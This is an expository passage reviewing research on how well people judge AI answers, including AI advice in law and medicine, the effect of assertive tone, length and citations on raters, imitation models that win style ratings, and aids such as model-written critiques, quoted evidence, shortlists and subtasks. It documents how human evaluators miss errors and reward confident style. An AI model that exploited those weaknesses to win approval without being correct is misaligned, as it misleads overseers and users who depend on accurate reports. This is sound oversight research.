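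People with less training don't always prefer the machine's answer. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* covers 70 pairs of answers by a physician and ChatGPT to real questions about medicines. A beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert preferred the physician's answer in 69, 68 and 70 cases respectively. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, they scored 0.94 on which answer was better but only 0.49 on which answers contained errors. The beginner found factual mistakes in 46% of ChatGPT's answers, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%. This suggests that someone can pick the better answer without reliably identifying what is wrong with the other.

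### Legal advice that people would act on

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) measured trust in legal advice. They wrote 18 short cases about British traffic, planning and property law, and got advice on each from a specialist lawyer and from GPT-4o. Laypeople rated, from 1 to 9, how confident they would feel acting on the advice.

| | GPT-4o's advice | Lawyers' advice | p |
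|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, source hidden (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 | < 0.001 |
| First experiment, source shown (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 | 0.28 |
| Repeat, source hidden (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 | 0.002 |

The preference for GPT-4o was small but appeared twice. It shrank when people knew the source, mainly because they then rated the lawyers' advice higher. Another 110 people tried to tell which texts the lawyers had written. Given one text by a lawyer and one by GPT-4o, they would correctly identify the lawyer's about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

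Schneiders and colleagues didn't check whether the advice was correct, so their ratings can't show that people trusted the wrong source. Some of the cases suggest the choice could matter. One person asks about a metal fence that the council has rejected in favour of plain timber. GPT-4o cites two Acts of Parliament and recommends complying with the council. The lawyer says that a fence of permitted height needs no planning permission, and that the rules don't restrict its material or colour unless the property is listed or in a protected area. If the lawyer is right, someone who followed GPT-4o's advice might give up a legal fence. Both answers cite legislation, and a layperson would have to look up the planning rules to see which citation settles the question.

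The lawyers' answers were longer than GPT-4o's (170 words on average versus 124), so length doesn't explain the preference either. GPT-4o's language was more complex by a standard readability measure. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have taken complexity as a sign of quality, but they didn't test this. The lawyers also hedged more, as people tend to when they can lose a licence or face a negligence claim.

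Reports from people who have used such advice don't establish how good it is. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) analyses Reddit posts by people who had used AI for legal problems. Among posts describing a definite consequence, favourable accounts outnumber adverse ones by about 20 to 1. But nobody verified the outcomes, and people who never discover that their advice was wrong can't report it. People may also get a good result despite bad advice. Of the posts that mention false legal information from the AI, 15% describe a favourable outcome and 10% an adverse one.

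### Assertive wording

Field studies can show what people prefer but rarely why, because a chatbot's answers differ from a professional's in many ways at once. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) changed one feature at a time. They instructed several models to write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in different tones. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked the factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves. The table leaves out cases in which a model refused to answer.

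| How the model had to write | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautiously and uncertainly | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertively and persuasively | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| In simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| In complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Even if every error that crowdworkers marked was real, they caught only about one in five when the model had no special instruction, and one in eleven when it wrote assertively. When it wrote cautiously, they marked more errors, although the researchers found fewer. The complexity of the writing had little effect on how many they marked. The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers checked only about 60 answers for each row and knew what they hoped to find. But those limitations can't explain the gap for assertive answers between the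 crowdworkers' 2.2% and the researchers' 24.6%.

Hosking and colleagues also found that crowdworkers' general impression of an answer affected how they judged its facts. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed them an answer that a model had written to a different question. The mismatch made the answer irrelevant without making its statements any less true, but crowdworkers still marked more factual errors in it.

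A separate group rated the overall quality of the answers, which measures preference. Refusing to answer lowered the rating most, and factual errors much less. Quality ratings also rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). Better answers may have sounded more assertive, but training a model on these ratings would still reward it for sounding sure.

How assertive a model sounds is almost unrelated to how certain it is, so tone is a poor cue to whether an answer is right. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a correlation of only 0.06 between an answer's assertiveness and the model's internal certainty. People do notice the tone, since their own ratings of assertiveness agreed fairly well with the automatic measure in that comparison (0.55).

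### What longer explanations do

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested length and wording together. Their 301 participants read a model's answers to exam or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each was right. To measure how well people told right answers from wrong ones, the researchers used the area under the curve (AUC):

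AUC = the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer got the higher probability

On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfectly telling correct answers from incorrect ones scores 1, participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The probabilities that the models internally assigned to their own answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so the models held information about their likely mistakes that readers could not get from the text.

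In a second experiment, each answer came with a statement of confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations were typically 115 words and the short ones 34. People thought answers were more likely to be right when the explanations were longer, but they did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and the statement of confidence.

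Longer answers are not always more convincing, however. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) estimates that people correctly rejected 54% of wrong answers of medium length, but only 31% of long ones and 25% of short ones. They also correctly accepted right answers most often at medium length (81%), though length made less difference. Short answers may give readers nothing to find fault with, and long ones may make the mistake harder to find. Hosking and colleagues found that quality ratings also rose with length until the answers became repetitive.

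Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at judgments where the model's wording happened to match its internal certainty. People were better calibrated in these cases and better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate. Learning that a model is unsure doesn't tell a layperson the right answer. Across all the exam experiments, participants who overrode the model were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

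### Citations

A citation looks like a better cue than tone or length, because the reader can follow it. But it may also persuade people who don't read the source carefully, and expertise doesn't prevent this. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical cases alone and then with a model's advice. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, so the advice was helpful overall. The effect of a citation depended on whether the advice was right:

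| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Physician was wrong and adopted right advice | 34% | 77% |
| Physician was right and gave way to wrong advice | 8% | 65% |

Without a supporting citation, physicians were about four times as likely to adopt right advice as wrong advice. With a supporting citation, they usually adopted the advice whether it was right or wrong. But the physicians judged whether a citation supported the advice, and those who already found the advice convincing may have been more likely to see support. The citations may therefore have changed their minds less than the table suggests.

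Citations influence laypeople's ratings, but they didn't mark the more accurate answers in Google's medical summaries. *Does the Citation Matter?* reports no relationship between how well a summary's sources supported it and how well it scored on physicians' marking schemes (correlation 0.01). A source can support every sentence of a summary and still be wrong, or omit what the patient most needs to know. The 320 summaries without sources scored about the same as the 3,140 that had them. For 2,065 questions, physicians had named a specific false or harmful claim that an answer should avoid, and 22% of the summaries made at least one such claim.

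### Copying the style of a better model

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, show that style can earn a weak model high ratings. They trained smaller models on tens of thousands of ChatGPT conversations. About 70 crowdworkers then compared the best of these imitations with ChatGPT on 255 requests, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the imitation's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Yet on tests of factual knowledge, exam questions and programming, the imitations did no better than the same models before this training, and sometimes worse.

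One request asked how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an older way of training a model by trial and error. Both ChatGPT's answer and the imitation's had an introduction, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and explained that actor-critic methods add a critic, a second network that estimates how well things are going. REINFORCE uses no critic, but the imitation's answer described it as already having a separate one for each action. Gudibande and colleagues judged the imitation's whole answer inaccurate, but a crowdworker without this knowledge would see two answers with the same structure and the same confident tone.

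The crowdworkers rated which answers they preferred, and not all of their ratings were mistakes. Training had made the imitation models much better at following instructions, which matters more than factual knowledge for many requests. The 70% also includes ties, which may be a reasonable rating from people who can't tell which answer is right. But a developer who relied on these ratings would have concluded that the imitation models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Using GPT-4, a stronger model, as the judge would not have corrected this impression, because its ratings followed the same pattern. The gap showed up only on tests with an answer key. When the researchers instead trained a model on 6,000 factual questions with ChatGPT's answers, its accuracy on such questions rose close to ChatGPT's.

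## Critiques, shortlists and subtasks as help in finding errors

Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors without help, and the workers caught only about one in five. A model can shorten the search for errors by pointing to possible faults, gathering evidence, listing several candidate answers or splitting a question into parts. Unlike a debater, the model does not argue for one answer, though some of these aids still give the judge a conclusion to accept.

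### Checking one fault instead of a whole answer

A critique is a short statement of something wrong with an answer. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example in which a model adds 505,579 and 900,050 and gets 1,505,629. The critique is that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. A reader then needs to check only that column, where 5 + 9 with nothing carried gives a 4.

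They also explain the advantage in terms of complexity theory. Let V(a, c) = 1 if critique c identifies a real fault in answer a, and 0 otherwise. Then

a is sound if V(a, c) = 0 for every possible critique c

An unaided judge has to search through the possible faults. When a critic model does the searching, the judge only has to work out V for the critiques the model offers. This should let people supervise harder tasks than they could by checking answers directly, if the model finds the faults and the judge gets V right.

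Saunders and colleagues tested whether model-written critiques help people find faults in summaries of one aspect of a text. For example, one summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and one critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting was a video game. OpenAI's contractors wrote as many critiques of each summary as they could. Half the time, they also saw up to eight model-written critiques, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. They found about 50% more faults with this help, mostly by adopting the model's critiques.

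People who see eight ready-made critiques may accept bad ones, so they could report more faults without finding more real ones. The researchers therefore had some writers plant a subtle flaw. These writers later checked whether the contractors had found it and whether the contractors' other critiques were valid.

| Summaries with a planted flaw | Without help | With the model's critiques |
|---|---|---|
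| Contractors who found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The critiques helped, though contractors still missed more than half of the planted flaws. With the critiques, contractors found something to criticise in 78% of the model's own summaries, up from 54% without them, and their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

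Finding more faults doesn't necessarily lead to better verdicts. In an earlier attempt, Saunders and colleagues had people compare two answers and measured their accuracy against the consensus of five unaided people. Critiques written by humans significantly improved accuracy, but the improvement from the model's critiques was small enough to be due to chance.

### Bugs found and bugs invented

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model that critiques computer programs. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and then rated critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained CriticGPT on these ratings with RLHF.

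Other contractors from the same pool reviewed programs for comparison. They had a median of five years' experience with the programming language, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per program. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and also to unfamiliar software libraries and the difficulty of some bugs.

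On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique reported more of the serious problems than contractors working alone, and about as many as CriticGPT. They also reported fewer nonexistent bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT, though more than people working alone. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own, so they contributed mainly by filtering its critique.

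Filtering critiques can be easy or hard. One program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", so it checked whether the file's path began with those characters. One critique from CriticGPT was that a folder with a similar name would pass the check. Anyone can confirm this, because "/safedir2/secret" also begins with "/safedir". Another was that the program could only read files, although nobody had asked for one that could write them.

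The critic model objected that an encryption program used an outdated name for a library and ignored a tag used to detect tampering. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the model's comments on this program describes a bug that doesn't exist. A judge who doesn't know the library has no obvious way to tell which.

Critiques that make more claims catch more bugs and also invent more. To control this trade-off, the researchers generated 28 versions of each critique and kept the one with the highest value of

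reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised

A larger λ favours longer critiques. They don't know which setting would be best for people who rate answers for RLHF.

### The critique also needs a judge

The value of critiques depends heavily on whether the judge rejects false objections, as a small calculation can illustrate. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and the model is right 75% of the time. A critic objects to every answer, and half of its objections to wrong answers identify a real fault. The judge agrees with all the real objections and a share u of the false ones, and rejects an answer whenever they agree with an objection to it.

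Out of 100 answers, the judge would have accepted 15 wrong ones and 67.5 right ones without the critic. With it, the judge catches another 15 × (0.5 + 0.5u) wrong answers but loses 67.5u right ones. The critic therefore improves accuracy only if

7.5 + 7.5u > 67.5u

which means that u must be below 12.5%. If the model were right 95% of the time, u would have to be below 2%. A critic that objected only when it was fairly sure would make the judge's task easier, but would also miss more faults.

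The experiments give some reason to doubt that people can judge critiques this well. Saunders and colleagues found that people agreed with each other about which of two critiques was better about 75% of the time, no more often than they did when comparing two answers. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors agreed more when they had a description of a known bug to compare the critiques with, but nobody has such a description outside an experiment.

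This also makes one of their most striking results hard to interpret. They ran a version of the critic on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which didn't involve code. When the critic named a problem, people reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases said the problem substantially lowered their rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the rating was similarly low only 6% of the time. But the first group included only answers in which the critic had named a problem, and there was no answer key to show whether its objections were right or just persuasive.

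In another test, McAleese and colleagues did have an answer key. Contractors saw two programs for a hard contest problem, one that passed all the official tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to choose between them without running either. Critiques made no significant difference to their accuracy. The model had needed many attempts to write a working program, while the critic had one attempt at each critique and couldn't spot the bugs.

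A critic may also detect flaws that it can't describe. Saunders and colleagues had models choose between two summaries by estimating which was more likely to contain a flaw. This worked better than having the models write critiques and rejecting the summary that received the more serious valid critique. The difference was no smaller for larger models.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues tested whether a fact-checking model's output helped people judge single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The model split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers showed people different parts of this output to see which parts were useful.

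They concentrated on 280 sentences where the model was unsure and its verdict was right only 60.5% of the time. Unaided people were right 69.3% of the time, so they already did better than if they had always accepted the model's verdict. The researchers compared nine kinds of help, with about 72 people in each group. The only one that significantly improved accuracy was showing people the search results and the selected quotations, which made them right 73.3% of the time (p = 0.023).

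| What people saw | Accuracy when the model's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the model | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and a verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than unaided |
| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change |
| Reasoning and evidence for both verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

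The model's reasoning and verdict helped most when the model was right, but when it was wrong they did enough harm to cancel the benefit. The quotations helped when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that a search can turn up useful evidence even when the model's conclusion is wrong. Their interface ensured that each quotation came from the web page, although the page itself might be unreliable.

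The result's p-value of 0.023 would not be significant after a strict correction for comparing nine kinds of help. Jain and colleagues then gave the quotations to a larger group of 264 people and combined their majority verdicts with the model's, using the model's verdict whenever the model was confident. This scored 91.3% on all 1,918 sentences, compared with 89.3% when the human verdicts came from unaided people and 87.7% for the model alone. But the unaided verdicts came from an earlier round, and many of the same people had practised since then, which may explain part of the two-point gain.

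Unaided individuals improved with practice, from 75.1% correct on all the sentences in the first round to 82.7% in the last. By the last round, on the sentences where the model was unsure, the quotations no longer made a measurable difference (p = 0.647), and seeing the model's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy (p = 0.004). People had probably learnt to find much of the same evidence themselves.

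### Two candidate answers

A shortlist gives the judge several possible answers, in the hope that comparing them will make the judge think about why the leading one might be wrong. Xu and colleagues showed 46 raters GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to each question, with a short explanation of each answer. They used questions on which the model was unsure and scored 122 of them, each answered by three people.

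Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. On the 46 questions the model got right, individual accuracy rose by 17.4 points, from 43.5% to 60.9% (p = 0.006). On the 76 it got wrong, individual accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.213).

People adopted one of the model's suggestions 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. When it was wrong, those who adopted a suggestion were right 22.0% of the time, presumably because the second suggestion was sometimes correct. Those who rejected the suggestions did slightly better, at 28.9%. On some of the science questions and reasoning puzzles, people passed over the right answer even though it was second on the list.

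Shortlists seemed to help most with long stories, where a suggested answer gave people something specific to look for in the text. On questions that required a web search, a wrong suggestion could lead people to stop looking. The table shows how many questions the majority of three raters got right, excluding 17 about detecting deception. It also includes the results for subtasks.

| Questions | Number | Unaided | Two suggested answers | Subtasks | Model alone |
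|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, long stories | 16 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| FACTS Search | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| BIG-Bench, mostly reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond | 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 105 | 34 | 34 | 36 | 32 |

Individuals were more accurate with a shortlist than without one, but their majority vote was not. Everyone who judged a question saw the same two suggestions, so their mistakes probably overlapped more and voting corrected fewer of them.

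### Splitting the question

Subtasks are meant to let people contribute where the model needs them most. In the same study, GPT-5-mini split each question into an average of about nine parts, answered each part and stated its confidence. A person had to answer any part for which the model's confidence was below 0.8. The model then combined all the answers into a final one. Xu and colleagues collected data from 59 people for this condition.

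The largest gain was 25 points on QuALITY, but it is weak evidence about human judgment. It amounts to four more right answers out of 16, and it only raised the score to match the model's own. The model sent people just 0.5% of the QuALITY subtasks, so the model produced nearly everything that went into the final answers. Xu and colleagues suggest that splitting the question focused attention on the relevant passages, but people could have got the same score by accepting the model's answers.

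FACTS Search is a better example of subtasks working as intended. Its questions often combine several facts, such as which politician joined a council in the year of some other event. People received almost half of the subtasks and could look up each fact separately. Their final answers were right on 11 of 20 questions, compared with 9 for unaided people and 6 for the model.

On GPQA Diamond, the score fell from 6 right answers out of 12 to 1, a drop of 41.7 percentage points. The one question answered correctly was about a chemical synthesis in which each step followed from the last. Most of the others required expert knowledge and the ability to consider several constraints together, such as a molecule's symmetry and its spectrum. Solving the parts separately doesn't ensure that the answers fit together. On some questions, the model answered every part with at least 90% confidence, asked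 people no questions, and still reached a wrong conclusion that the procedure had no way to catch.

Splitting a question into subtasks can also leave out the hard part. On some logic puzzles, the model made a subtask for translating each person's statement into symbols but none for working out which statements could be true together.

The fall on GPQA is based on too few questions to be conclusive. The unaided score may also be too high, because the first option was correct for every GPQA question in this study, which would have helped anyone who tended to choose it.

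### A larger test of shortlists and subtasks

A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, covers 3,957 questions and 416 raters. The shortlists contained up to three answers from a Claude model, in random order and without the model's confidence, so that raters would not simply choose the first. A Gemini model prepared the subtasks. The table gives the accuracy of a majority of three raters.

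| | Unaided | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlist, all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Shortlist, questions the model got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Subtasks, all questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Subtasks, questions the model got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes. The researchers warn that the groups may have differed in ways other than the help they received, but the fall was about 15 points with both methods, which is large enough to take seriously. This fall doesn't necessarily conflict with the small rise that Xu and colleagues found on questions the model got wrong. Their unaided raters were right on only 19.3% of those questions, so misleading suggestions had fewer right answers to turn into wrong ones.

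Changing the order of the shortlist didn't solve the problem. On questions about emotional intelligence in conversations, when the model's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right answer only 16% of the time. Choosing at random would have given at least 33%. People couldn't see which answer the model had ranked first, so they must often have found the same wrong answer convincing.

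The subtasks often left people with little to do. On questions about different cultures, the model had already filled in 96% of the parts, and in 86.5% of sessions no part was blank. People mostly reviewed the model's conclusions, much as they would have with a single answer.

### Checks that could expose a wrong answer

In most of these results, people benefit from help they can check, such as a quotation, a missing detail in a summary or a file path that gets past a security test. They benefit much less from a conclusion, because they tend to accept it whether or not it is right.

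The research questions that GPT-4 wrote for Recchia and colleagues' participants don't fit so neatly. They gave people plenty to check, yet accuracy did not improve. What matters is whether a check would come out differently if the answer were wrong. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the check = odds before × P(finding if the answer is right) / P(finding if it is wrong)

Looking up the Lojban phrases that both translations shared should not change the odds, because the last ratio is 1 for those phrases. The "/safedir2" path is a much better check, because a correct program would not open the file.

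The fact-checking results support this refinement. Search results alone gave people material to check but did not help them, while quotations chosen for their relevance to a claim did help. People also have to be able to do the check. Although a suggested answer is a conclusion, someone with the story at hand can test it by looking for the passage that would confirm or refute it.

This is a serious limitation for judges who lack knowledge. The contractors who wrote critiques of summaries could have read the whole text in a few minutes, and those who reviewed programs were experienced programmers. But the reader who gave up chemistry at school could not tell whether a critic's objection about the methyl group was right.
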